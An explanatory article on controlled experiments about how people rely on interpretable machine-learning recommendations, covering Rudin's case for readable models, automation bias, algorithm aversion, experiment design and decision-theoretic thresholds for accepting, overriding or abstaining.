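# How people accept and override interpretable machine-learning recommendations in controlled experiments

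## What does it mean to rely too much on a model one can read?

Interpretable machine-learning models are simple enough for a person to read in full and work through by hand. Researchers propose them for settings in which a person makes the final decision, such as criminal justice, medicine and lending. Controlled experiments examine how people respond to these models' recommendations, and whether seeing how a model works helps people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

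Suppose a participant in one of these experiments plays the part of a judge. The file on the screen describes a man of 30 with one prior offence. He now faces an assault charge, and the details are far worse than the name of the charge suggests. The model predicts that police will not arrest him again within two years, and the screen shows the whole of the model:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
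- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The participant can check in a few seconds that none of the earlier lines apply to the man, so the last one does, and can see that no line mentions the current charge. Researchers have used the word "overreliance" in two ways. One judges whether the participant relied too much on the prediction by what happens to the man, and the other by what the participant had reason to think beforehand.

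### Readable models, black boxes and explanations

The four lines are a real model, which the CORELS algorithm found by searching records from Broward County, Florida, for short if-then patterns. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* to show how small a working model can be.

Readable models include if-then rules, linear models with visible weights, and point scores. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A made-up example for monthly rent might start at 400 euros, add 12 for each square metre and subtract 5 for each minute's walk to the station, which gives 950 euros for a flat of 50 square metres ten minutes away. A point score is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. Rudin gives one for the risk of arrest within three years of release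 from prison. Two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. A total of zero points corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, and two points to 73.1%.

Rudin's notion of interpretability varies with the domain and comes in degrees. It covers models short enough to work through by hand, but also models with a single light constraint, such as that the prediction must rise whenever a certain variable rises. The experiments mostly need the stricter kind, where a participant can follow the full calculation.

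Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box only because it is secret; judging by its documentation, people could understand it if the company published it. In an experiment, a model is a black box if participants see only its outputs, however simple or complicated it is. An experimenter can therefore turn the four-line rule into a black box by hiding the four lines, without changing any of its recommendations.

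A post-hoc explanation describes a model's prediction but isn't part of the model. It may be a list of the most influential features, or a sentence such as Rudin's example for a credit model, that people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. Such an explanation can misdescribe the model, which can't happen with the four lines because they are the model.

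### Accepting, overriding and the two senses of overreliance

Participants accept a recommendation when their final decision matches it and override it when their final decision differs. Some experiments also let participants abstain, which means choosing neither answer and taking a payoff known in advance, such as a few cents per skipped case.

Overreliance is usually defined by its outcome. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it as adopting an output that is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not, and traces the idea to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who treated "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures. Underreliance, the counterpart of disuse, means overriding a recommendation that was right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. People sometimes accept advice from a system they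 distrust because they have nothing better.

People rely appropriately on a model when they accept its right recommendations and override its wrong ones because they can tell them apart. A good score alone doesn't show this, since someone who accepts everything from a model that is right nine times in ten will also do well. Researchers have not agreed on how to define appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views in use. Ten of the studies checked whether people's final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten looked at people who had first disagreed with the advice and checked whether they were correct to switch or to keep their answer. The remaining two examined how much the technology dominated the decision, whether the effect was good or bad.

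All three views depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, so luck can determine whether a participant overrelied. In the opening case, a participant who accepted the prediction overrelied if police arrest the man next spring but relied well if they do not, even though the file and the participant's reasoning are the same either way. A stricter definition removes this dependence on luck: accepting a recommendation is overreliance only if the information available at the time gave good reason to reject it. Suppose a model errs on one case in ten and nothing on the screen distinguishes those cases. Accepting every time is then the best anyone can do, yet under the outcome-based views a tenth of those acceptances still count as overreliance.

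Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the outcome sense can also mislead researchers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. A person accepts 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and so gets 75 cases right. Of the 25 mistakes, 15 come from accepting wrong advice, which makes overreliance look like the main problem, even though the person would have gotten 80 right by accepting every recommendation.

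Guo and colleagues propose comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it fully. This decision-maker's expected payoff is the rational benchmark. They define overreliance as siding with the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would in cases where the person's own judgment differs from the model's. Because this is a rate over many cases, it cannot show that a person was wrong to accept any single recommendation.

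To show that participants relied too much on a recommendation given what they knew, an experiment has to give them decisive evidence against it. Skitka did this in *Automation*, an early report to NASA, with students at a simulated flight display. The students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that an automated aid sometimes erred. The aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and on average the students followed about four of them, even though they had the information to recognize the mistakes.

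### Knowing the rule and knowing where it fails

People who work with a model form a picture of how it decides and where it goes wrong, which psychologists call a mental model. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, argue that inaccurate mental models lead to misplaced reliance. Reading the model directly supplies the first part of this picture, how the model decides. Anyone who has understood the four lines can predict the model's output for any defendant, which is the ability a simulation test measures.

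The other half is the error boundary, which separates the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) warn against confusing it with the decision boundary, which separates the cases where the model gives one answer from those where it gives another. They describe a doctor who receives a model's advice on whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient programme meant to prevent readmission to hospital. The model might err for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who had learned this from experience would know when to override the model, even without knowing how it worked. Knowing every weight in the model would not necessarily tell the doctor where it errs.

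The reason is that errors depend on the world as well as on the model. The four lines show that the model predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, but the reader needs feedback on past cases or knowledge of the subject to work out which of those men police will actually arrest.

Still, a readable rule does offer clues about when to doubt it. The rule predicts that a man with no record will be arrested if he is assessed the day before he turns 21, but not if he is assessed a day later. Nobody believes that his risk drops overnight, so a careful reader has reason to doubt predictions near the cut-off. A reader can also see which information the rule leaves out. Bansal and colleagues note that a doctor may know whether a patient takes the prescribed medication when the electronic record lacks that information. With a readable model, the doctor can at least confirm that the prediction did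 not use it.

### Rudin's expectation

Rudin begins her case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions with the weakness of post-hoc explanations. An explanation cannot match its black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know which 10%. Even when an explanation matches the model's outputs, it may reach them for different reasons. In the recidivism data Rudin discusses, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation could use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that does not use it.

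Rudin rejects the standard objection that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Rudin's example is Broward County, where the four-line rule had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin grants that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that interpretability is much harder even to define in image recognition. The experiments on reliance mostly involve structured data with meaningful features, where Rudin's argument is strongest.

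COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to consider it themselves. Rudin suspects that many do not know COMPAS leaves it out. With a transparent model, a judge could see what is missing and correct for it.

Rudin's comparison of accuracy rests on court data, but her prediction that a judge will spot what the rule leaves out is a supposition. It is plausible but assumes a lot. The judge has to read the rule, notice that something is missing, decide that it matters for this defendant, and then override a recommendation that is usually sound. The expectation being tested is that people who can read a model will accept more of its right recommendations and override more of its wrong ones. Two older lines of research give reasons to doubt that this comes easily, and some later experiments have found that showing people how a model works can even make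 its errors harder to notice.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Accepting a bad recommendation from a readable model is a commission error.

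*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also makes a distinction relevant to the stricter sense of overreliance. In weak automation bias, people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach. In strong automation bias, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A participant shows the weak form by never reading the four lines, and the strong form by reading them, seeing that the assault plays no part in the prediction, thinking that it should, and accepting the prediction regardless. Printing the rule on the screen could help with the weak form if participants look at it, but it is hard to see what it would do about the strong form.

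Experts also rely too much on AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Conti, 2026) concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do too little to reduce the bias. That conclusion concerns explanations in general, and a model that people can read in full might do better.

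People can also rely too little on a model, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. The paper defines an algorithm as any evidence-based formula or rule, which includes readable ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) nevertheless treats interpretable models as a possible remedy, on the grounds that people often resist good algorithms because they cannot understand them.

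Later research has somewhat weakened the 2015 result. Steyvers and Kumar observe that participants in that study made one choice for all future forecasts and did not learn how it had hurt their results. In later experiments, people decided case by case and showed no general aversion. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer research and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that varied widely by context. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for a personal touch.

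Readability could increase either tendency. A participant may trust a short rule because it looks sensible, when they should have checked it against the file. The rule's visible crudeness may also make someone reluctant to use a model that beats their own judgment. A change in how often people accept advice is therefore weak evidence for or against Rudin's expectation. Researchers also sort each decision by whether the advice was right, as well as by whether the person took it, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

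## How is an experiment staged, from learning a rule to the final choice?

Skitka's students could recognize the automated aid's mistakes because their gauges were always correct. When participants have no such reference, an experimenter can teach them the task and check that they have learned it before introducing a model, so that they can recognize the model's mistakes.

A full experiment of this kind has seven stages. Participants read instructions and answer questions about them, learn the task from examples with feedback, and take a test on it. The experimenter then introduces the model and tests whether participants can predict its output. Only after that do they make decisions with its recommendations, and at the end they answer some closing questions. Many experiments are much shorter. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants read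 instructions, do two practice trials and go straight on to classifying ten items. (A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that a person can name, then classifies the case from those features.)

In an invented task that illustrates the purpose of the longer sequence, a participant decides whether devices are faulty. The screen shows whether each device is hot, noisy, old, or recently serviced. A device is faulty if it is hot and either noisy or old, unless it was serviced recently. The participant learns this whole rule. The model, introduced later, does not use the service record, so it predicts a fault whenever a device is hot and either noisy or old.

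Four yes-or-no facts make sixteen possible devices:

| Device | Number of combinations | True state | Model's prediction | Choice of someone who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, and noisy or old or both, no recent service | 3 | Faulty | Faulty | Accept |
| Hot, and noisy or old or both, recent service | 3 | Working | Faulty | Override |
| Hot, but quiet and new | 2 | Working | Working | Accept |
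| Not hot | 8 | Working | Working | Accept |

If all sixteen kinds of device come up equally often, the model is right 81% of the time, close to the 80% in the concept-bottleneck experiment. It is wrong only about the three kinds of serviced device that it predicts to be faulty. It is right about the other five kinds of serviced device, so a participant who overrode it on every serviced device would do worse than one who accepted every prediction.

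### Teaching the rule and checking that it stuck

Participants read instructions that describe the task and what each answer pays, then answer a few comprehension questions. Those who answer incorrectly read the instructions again or leave the study. Without this check, researchers couldn't tell participants who rely too much on the model from those who agree with it because they think their bonus depends on it.

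The content of the instructions also limits what researchers can conclude. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can attribute poor decisions to bias only if participants had the information a rational agent would need to find the best decision. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to identify biased behaviour, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. In the device task, participants would need to know how common faults are and how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. If they aren't told, a participant who is slightly unsure of the rule may accept "faulty" for a serviced device out of caution rather than bias.

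Next, participants learn the rule from examples. They see a device, answer "faulty" or "working", and find out at once whether they were right. Printing the rule would be faster, but participants with the readable model could then decide whether to override it just by comparing two short texts. Learning from examples is also closer to how people learn a trade. It is less reliable, though, because only about four in 20 randomly chosen devices would be serviced devices that would otherwise count as faulty. An experimenter who wants everyone to learn this exception has to show it more often than it would appear by chance.

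Participants then take a test on new devices, without feedback, to measure what they have learned. A good test includes plenty of faulty devices and several cases where a half-learned rule gives the wrong answer. Only three of the sixteen combinations are faulty, so if each appears equally often, a participant who answers "working" every time scores 81% and passes an 80% mark. Someone who has learned a cruder rule, that hot devices without a recent service are faulty, gets fifteen of the sixteen right and misses only the device that is hot, quiet, new and unserviced.

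Without a test of whether participants learned the rule, an experimenter can't tell why someone accepts the model's answer of "faulty" for a hot, noisy device that was recently serviced. The participant may have deferred to the model despite knowing better, or may never have learned that servicing matters. Only the first is overreliance in the strict sense. To avoid this problem, experimenters usually analyse only the people who passed the test. But these people are probably more attentive than average, and may also read the model more carefully, so the result may understate how often other people would accept the model's errors.

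Training also makes a disappointing result easier to interpret, because the experimenter can rule out that participants misunderstood the task. Ustun (2025), who co-wrote *Discrimination Exposed?*, reports that explanations did not help people detect algorithmic discrimination even when the experimenters had trained them and controlled their beliefs. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), an earlier experiment on loan predictions, found that explanations helped people notice bias when a model used gender directly, but not when it used the applicant's university. This is probably because a list of influential features shows gender if the model uses it, but a reader has to know from elsewhere that the university correlates with gender. In the device task, participants similarly have to supply what they know about servicing, because the model's rule doesn't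 mention it.

### Invented tasks and familiar ones

The devices are artificial so that participants start with roughly the same beliefs. Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, name people's prior beliefs as one reason it is hard to tell whether interpretability improves decisions. A participant who accepts a wrong prediction may already have believed it. The devices don't fully remove this problem, since most people expect an old, noisy machine to break down. Meaningless symbols would solve it, but participants would find the task very dull.

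Other experimenters choose tasks that people already know something about, such as guessing apartment prices, judging the fat content of a meal or working out someone's occupation from a short biography. These tasks need little or no training and let participants draw on ordinary knowledge, as people do in real decisions. But the experimenter doesn't know what each participant knows, and so can't easily say whether accepting a particular recommendation was unreasonable.

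In an artificial task, a person who learned a rule twenty minutes ago is probably less sure of it than a technician who has repaired these machines for years, and may give it up more readily when a model disagrees. The amount of overreliance in such a task is therefore a poor guide to the amount among experts. Comparisons between groups are safer, because everyone in the experiment learned the rule in the same way. Bansal and colleagues also used an invented task, set on an assembly line, so that they could control exactly where a model failed.

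### Introducing the model

Participants with the readable model now see its rule, which predicts that a device is faulty if it is hot and either noisy or old, and working otherwise. Participants with the black-box version see only the predictions. Both groups should hear the same things about the model's accuracy and origin, because otherwise a difference between the groups might come from that information rather than from seeing the rule.

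The wording of the recommendation also needs care, because if only the readable model came with a probability, an experimenter could not separate the effect of the probability from the effect of the rule. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice, suggests that future work compare several forms of advice, including the phrase "more likely", an explicit recommendation, a calibrated probability and a confidence interval.

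The experimenter must also decide whether to tell participants that the model doesn't use the service record. Telling them tests whether they act on a gap they know about. If they aren't told, they have to notice the gap themselves, which is harder and closer to what Rudin expects of judges, who have to notice that the current charge is missing. Either way, the experimenter has to test participants' own knowledge before introducing the model. Once people have read the model's rule, some may adopt it and forget about servicing, and the experimenter could not use a later test to distinguish them from people who never learned the exception.

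### Simulation tests

Simulation tests come in two forms (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026). In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from a case and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case with the model's output and explanation, then predicts what the model would output if the case were different.

A forward question might describe a new, recently serviced device that is hot and noisy, and ask what the model will predict. The right answer is "faulty", even though the device is working. Questions like this are the most useful in the test because the model's output differs from the truth. On most other devices the two agree, so a participant could answer correctly from the rule they learned earlier, without ever looking at the model.

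In a counterfactual question, experimenters might describe a hot, noisy, new, unserviced device that the model predicts to be faulty, and ask what the model would predict if a technician had serviced it. The prediction would stay the same, whereas making the device quiet would change it to "working". Experimenters can also ask participants to name a change that flips the prediction. Making this device either cool or quiet would flip it. If the device were hot, noisy and old, cooling it would be the only single change that works, because the model predicts that a hot, old device is faulty even when it is quiet.

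*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that many explanations directly reveal the model's output, which makes a forward test, where people predict that output, trivial. The paper also compares people who see explanations with people who see the same examples without them, since people can learn something about the model from the examples alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two phases to test whether people predict a model better after seeing its explanations. With a readable model, experimenters must also choose whether to leave the rule on the screen during the test, so that participants only have to apply it, or remove it, so that they have to remember it.

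If the experimenter leaves out the simulation test, it is also unclear why a participant defers to the model. A participant who sees "faulty" next to a serviced device may assume that the model took the service into account and still found a fault. Given that mistaken belief, deferring is fairly sensible. A participant who knows that the model would give the same output with or without the service doesn't have that reason to defer.

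### Predicting the model's answer and making a decision

Some researchers test only whether people can predict a model's output, assuming that people who can will also use the model well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this assumption in two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of food. The AI in both was simulated and made planned errors on six of the photographs. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. Each participant who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

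In the first experiment, 183 people predicted whether the AI would decide that a plate's fat content reached a certain percentage. They saw the true fat content, so the task did not test their knowledge of food. They predicted correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and about 40% of the time when the explanation contained an error. They would have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting the true answer, assuming that each planned error led the AI to a wrong decision.

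In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendations. When a recommendation was right, accuracy was about the same with both kinds of explanation (78% with similar plates, 81% with ingredient lists). When it was wrong, people who saw similar plates answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% of the time for those who saw ingredient lists, a difference that had not appeared in the prediction experiment.

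People's preferences also reversed, with 62% preferring the AI that showed similar plates in the prediction experiment and 63% preferring the one that listed ingredients in the decision experiment, even though its errors misled them more often. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to check. People making their own decisions could skip that effort and follow the recommendation, but people predicting the AI's answer couldn't. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

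A smaller study by the same team fits this account. Eleven people made the food decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction experiment. The researchers think that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. If so, a simulation test just before the decision stage could have a similar effect, and participants might catch more of the model's errors. An experimenter can avoid this by putting the simulation test last, but by then participants have learned about the model from using it.

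The two main experiments differed in more than the question they asked, because only the people predicting the AI's answer saw the true fat content. They also involved different people, so they cannot show whether people who predict a model well also catch its errors. The AI was a simulated image recognizer with explanations attached, not a model that participants could read in full. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to treat predicting a model's answers as a substitute for deciding whether to accept them. A study that ends with a prediction test can show that people are able to follow a rule when asked. In the device task, a participant could correctly predict "faulty" for every hot, noisy, serviced device and then accept the model's answer every time.

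### One's own answer before the recommendation, or only after it

At the decision stage, participants see new devices with the model's recommendations. In some experiments, they first answer before seeing a recommendation. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes 50 rounds in which people chose one of 16 categories for a blurred image, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also records people's initial decisions and measures how often they switch when the AI disagrees.

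Asking for an answer before showing the recommendation lets the experimenter see people change their minds. If a participant answers "working" for a hot, noisy, serviced device and then switches to "faulty" after seeing the recommendation, the recommendation almost certainly caused the mistake. If the recommendation is on the screen from the start, the same final answer might be the participant's own error.

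But asking people to answer first also changes how they decide. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen that compared several ways of using an AI's advice. People performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. An experiment that asks for an answer first may therefore find less overreliance than would occur in a workplace where the recommendation appears together with the case. To imitate such a workplace, experimenters can show the recommendation with the case and use a separate group to estimate what people would have answered alone.

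### Feedback during the decisions

Experimenters must also decide whether to tell participants the outcome of each decision. With feedback, people can learn where the model fails. Even a participant who had forgotten about servicing might notice the pattern after the model wrongly called two or three serviced devices faulty. An experiment on learning a model's error boundary needs this feedback. But feedback interferes with testing whether people use what they already know, because their reliance on the model then changes during the experiment and depends partly on which errors they happened to see early.

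The concept-bottleneck experiment gives participants no feedback. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* gave none either, and its participants showed no learning overall. The paper suggests that later experiments could reveal the true answer, the AI's accuracy, or the accuracy of both the AI and the participant's first judgment. Each would teach participants something different. For example, a participant told only that the model was right on 81% of devices would learn that it is fairly good, but not that its errors all involve serviced devices.

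### Do long series of decisions cause overreliance?

Experiments on AI advice often ask participants for 20 to 50 decisions in a row, which few jobs do in quite this way. Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) whether participants get tired and stop checking the advice. If they do, some of the overreliance reported in the literature may come from how the experiments are designed.

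The 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with the help of a statistical model's predictions. Some also saw highlighted words as an explanation. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, and randomized the order. This let them track overreliance over time by measuring the share of participants who agreed with the wrong prediction in each block. One group completed all ten blocks in a single session, while the other took a break of at least an hour between blocks.

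Overreliance rose as the series went on. Among people who completed the series in one session, the fitted trend went from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. They also sped up, from roughly 24 seconds per biography to about 10. People may have put in less effort over time, but they may also have come to trust the model more with experience, which could happen outside the laboratory too.

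The short sessions were meant to settle the matter but did not. People who worked in short sessions were somewhat more overreliant in the analysis by block, but a comparison of each participant's overall rate found no significant difference. Overreliance fell slightly over time among those who worked in short sessions without explanations, but this may be noise, since there were only 47 people across four groups. In comments at the end, participants said they found the many sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have refreshed them.

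Zhang and colleagues do not settle the cause, and their experiment is too small to estimate how much long series contributed to earlier findings. Their use of blocks is still worth copying. In the device task, an experimenter should spread the serviced devices evenly over the decision stage, because if most came near the end, tiredness could be mistaken for a failure to use the rule. Even spacing is especially important because participants complete a training phase and two tests before they see the first recommendation.

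### Groups to compare

To isolate the effect of readability, an experimenter can compare a group that sees the model's rule with a group that sees the same recommendations without it. A third group should work without recommendations, because some people would give the wrong answer anyway and the experimenter might otherwise blame the model for their mistakes. *From Text to Trust* (2025) calculates how often people working alone agreed with wrong recommendations that they never saw. In one version of AI assistance it tested, people agreed with wrong recommendations less often than people working alone did.

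In the food experiment, people answered 46% of questions correctly without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. If the researchers had compared only the first and last groups, they might have credited the explanations with the full gain of 28 percentage points, even though the recommendations alone accounted for 22 of them.

Experimenters can also put the same person through more than one condition, as Buçinca and colleagues did with their two kinds of explanation. This takes fewer participants and removes differences between people from the comparison. But it works badly for comparing a readable model with its black-box version, because participants who have read the rule can't forget it. Most would have to see the black box first, which would mix up the effect of readability with the effects of practice and fatigue.

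### Closing questions

At the end, participants usually rate how much they trust the model, how well they understood it or how helpful they found it. In the food experiment, these ratings did not match behaviour well. People gave the AI with ingredient lists a higher trust score, 3.68 out of 5 against 3.44, although they caught fewer of its errors. They also felt they understood both kinds of explanation equally well. Asking people how well they understood therefore can't replace a simulation test.

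Open questions can be more useful. A participant who accepted "faulty" for several serviced devices might write that they forgot about servicing, or that they assumed the model had information they didn't. People are not always right about their own reasons, but researchers can check the answers against the two earlier tests.

Experimenters also use this stage to look for people who weren't really taking part. Buçinca and colleagues asked simple questions, such as what colour the sky is, and excluded 17 of 200 people from the first experiment because of their answers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* includes two attention checks and records how often participants leave the browser tab. Such a record would also be useful in the device task, where someone could keep the rule open in another window and pass every test without learning it.

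## When is it right to accept, override or abstain?

A participant who knows the device rule well should override the model whenever it labels a recently serviced device faulty. Someone who only partly remembers the rule has a harder choice, because they may be wrong when they disagree with the model. The best choice then depends on how likely the model is to be right about this device and on what each outcome pays.

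### The choice rule

Suppose a right answer earns *a*, a wrong one costs *c*, and abstaining earns *s* for certain. The task has only two answers, so if the model is wrong, the opposite answer is right. Let *p* be the probability that the model is right, given everything the participant knows about the case. The average payoffs are:

- Accept: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- Override: (1 − *p*)*a* − *pc*
- Abstain: *s*

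Accepting beats abstaining if *p* is above (*s* + *c*)/(*a* + *c*). Overriding beats abstaining if *p* is below (*a* − *s*)/(*a* + *c*). Between these two thresholds, the participant should abstain.

The middle range exists only if the upper threshold is higher than the lower one, which requires *s* to exceed (*a* − *c*)/2, the average payoff from choosing between the two answers by coin toss. Otherwise, participants should never abstain, and should accept whenever *p* is above one half.

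With *a* = 1, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.4, the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3. At *p* = 0.6, accepting earns 0.2 on average, while abstaining earns 0.4, so accepting a recommendation that is probably right can be a mistake. The rule assumes that participants want the highest average payoff. Those who dislike risk would abstain somewhat more often.

### When the participant and the model disagree

Suppose a black-box model classifies 75% of devices correctly, and the experimenter shows equal numbers of faulty and working ones. Assume also that the model and the participant are each as accurate on faulty devices as on working ones, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

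If the participant's own rule is 80% reliable, the model is right and the participant wrong in 0.75 × 0.2 = 15% of all cases. The reverse happens in 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. The model is therefore right in 15 out of every 35 disagreements, or about 43%. The same calculation for two other participants gives different best choices:

| Reliability of the participant's rule | *p* when they disagree | Accept | Override | Abstain | Best choice |
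|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.40 | Accept |
| 80% | 0.43 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.40 | Abstain |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Override |

The participant with the 80% rule is more reliable than the model but still shouldn't override it, because abstaining pays more. With these payoffs, overriding is the best choice only if the participant's rule is more than 87.5% reliable. Without the option to abstain, the threshold would be 75%.

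A participant whose own rule is no better than a coin toss should accept the recommendation, although a quarter of these acceptances will count as overreliance when judged by outcome. Overriding would be a poor choice even though it would sometimes turn out right.

Being able to read the model can change the best choice. Suppose a participant is 80% sure that a recent service makes an otherwise faulty device work, and the model predicts "faulty" for a hot, noisy device that was recently serviced. If the model is a black box, the disagreement gives the participant a reason to doubt their memory, since the model may have used the service record. By the arithmetic above, they should abstain. If they can read the model and know that it never had the service record, they can tell that it would predict "faulty" with or without the service. The disagreement is then no evidence against their memory,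 so *p* is the 20% chance that they have misremembered the exception, and they should override.

This is the best case for Rudin's expectation, and it depends on participants already knowing that servicing matters.

### What participants have to know first

The 0.43 figure also depends on how common faults are. If only three devices in sixteen are faulty and the model predicts "faulty", *p* falls to about 0.15, and the participant with the 80% rule should override instead of abstaining.

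In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), Hullman and colleagues list what participants need to know before researchers can call a poor decision biased: the possible choices, the possible states of the world, the payoff for each combination of choice and state, and enough about how the cases and predictions arise to work out the probabilities.

Once participants have this, their losses can come from four sources. They may start from the wrong base rate, misread the information on the screen, revise their beliefs by the wrong amount, or choose badly given what they believe. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four.

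Hullman and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise by describing an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights with the help of a model that predicts delays and is 80% accurate. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each delayed flight they book and each punctual one they turn down. Those who see explanations follow more of the model's wrong predictions, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

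The researchers didn't tell participants how often flights are delayed. The screen shows the model's confidence, but doesn't make clear whether that number is its accuracy on all similar flights or only on those for which it makes the same prediction. A model could be right about 80% of flights of a certain kind and still be wrong most of the time when it predicts a delay. A participant who follows a wrong prediction may therefore have made a sensible guess about the delay rate.

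The right choice also depends on the payoffs. In another version of the example, booking earns 50 cents if the flight is punctual and loses a dollar if it is late. Declining loses 50 cents if the flight is punctual and earns 80 cents if it is late. With these payoffs, a participant should book only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. A participant who doesn't know the payoffs might reasonably book when the chance of delay is 45%.

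Of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues assessed, only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and only seven clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to judge them. Fourteen paid a flat fee, so no choice paid better than another.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment on how physicians learn from evidence against an AI's suggestions, has a similar gap. The researchers did not say whether the AI had been validated, and they think participants probably assumed that it had been and that it made no errors. For someone who believes that, *p* is close to 1 and following the AI is the right choice. The belief becomes harder to defend as contrary evidence builds up, so the experiment may still have recorded real mistakes, but it is hard to say when they began.

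One objection is that real decision-makers rarely know base rates or exact payoffs. Hullman and colleagues don't rule out experiments that leave these out. Such experiments can show that a model raises or lowers accuracy, but not that participants decided badly. If researchers rely on participants' background knowledge to fill the gaps, they are partly testing whether participants share the researchers' beliefs.

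### How people revise their beliefs

Two datasets described in 2026 papers show how people arrive at something like *p*. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP means "data-generating process"), 377 people each looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and then estimated the probability again. The AI was right 76% of the time. About half the participants knew this and knew the AI's accuracy for people on each side of the age line, while the other half knew nothing about its record.

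People changed their estimates most when the AI's prediction contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. When the AI predicted "over", people who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised their estimates from 2.5% to 31.8% on average, while those who had put it between 40% and 50% raised theirs by only about eight percentage points. People barely changed their estimates when the prediction confirmed a confident belief.

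Participants who knew the AI's record could have calculated how far to change their estimates. The AI said "over" for 83% of the people over 21 and for 30% of those under 21, so this recommendation should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. If the AI's errors are independent of the participant's, an estimate of 45% should rise to about 69%, and one of 2.5% to only about 7%. By this standard, people moved too little when they were unsure and too far when they were nearly certain. The large moves may still have been sensible if people who report 2.5% know they are wrong more often than that.

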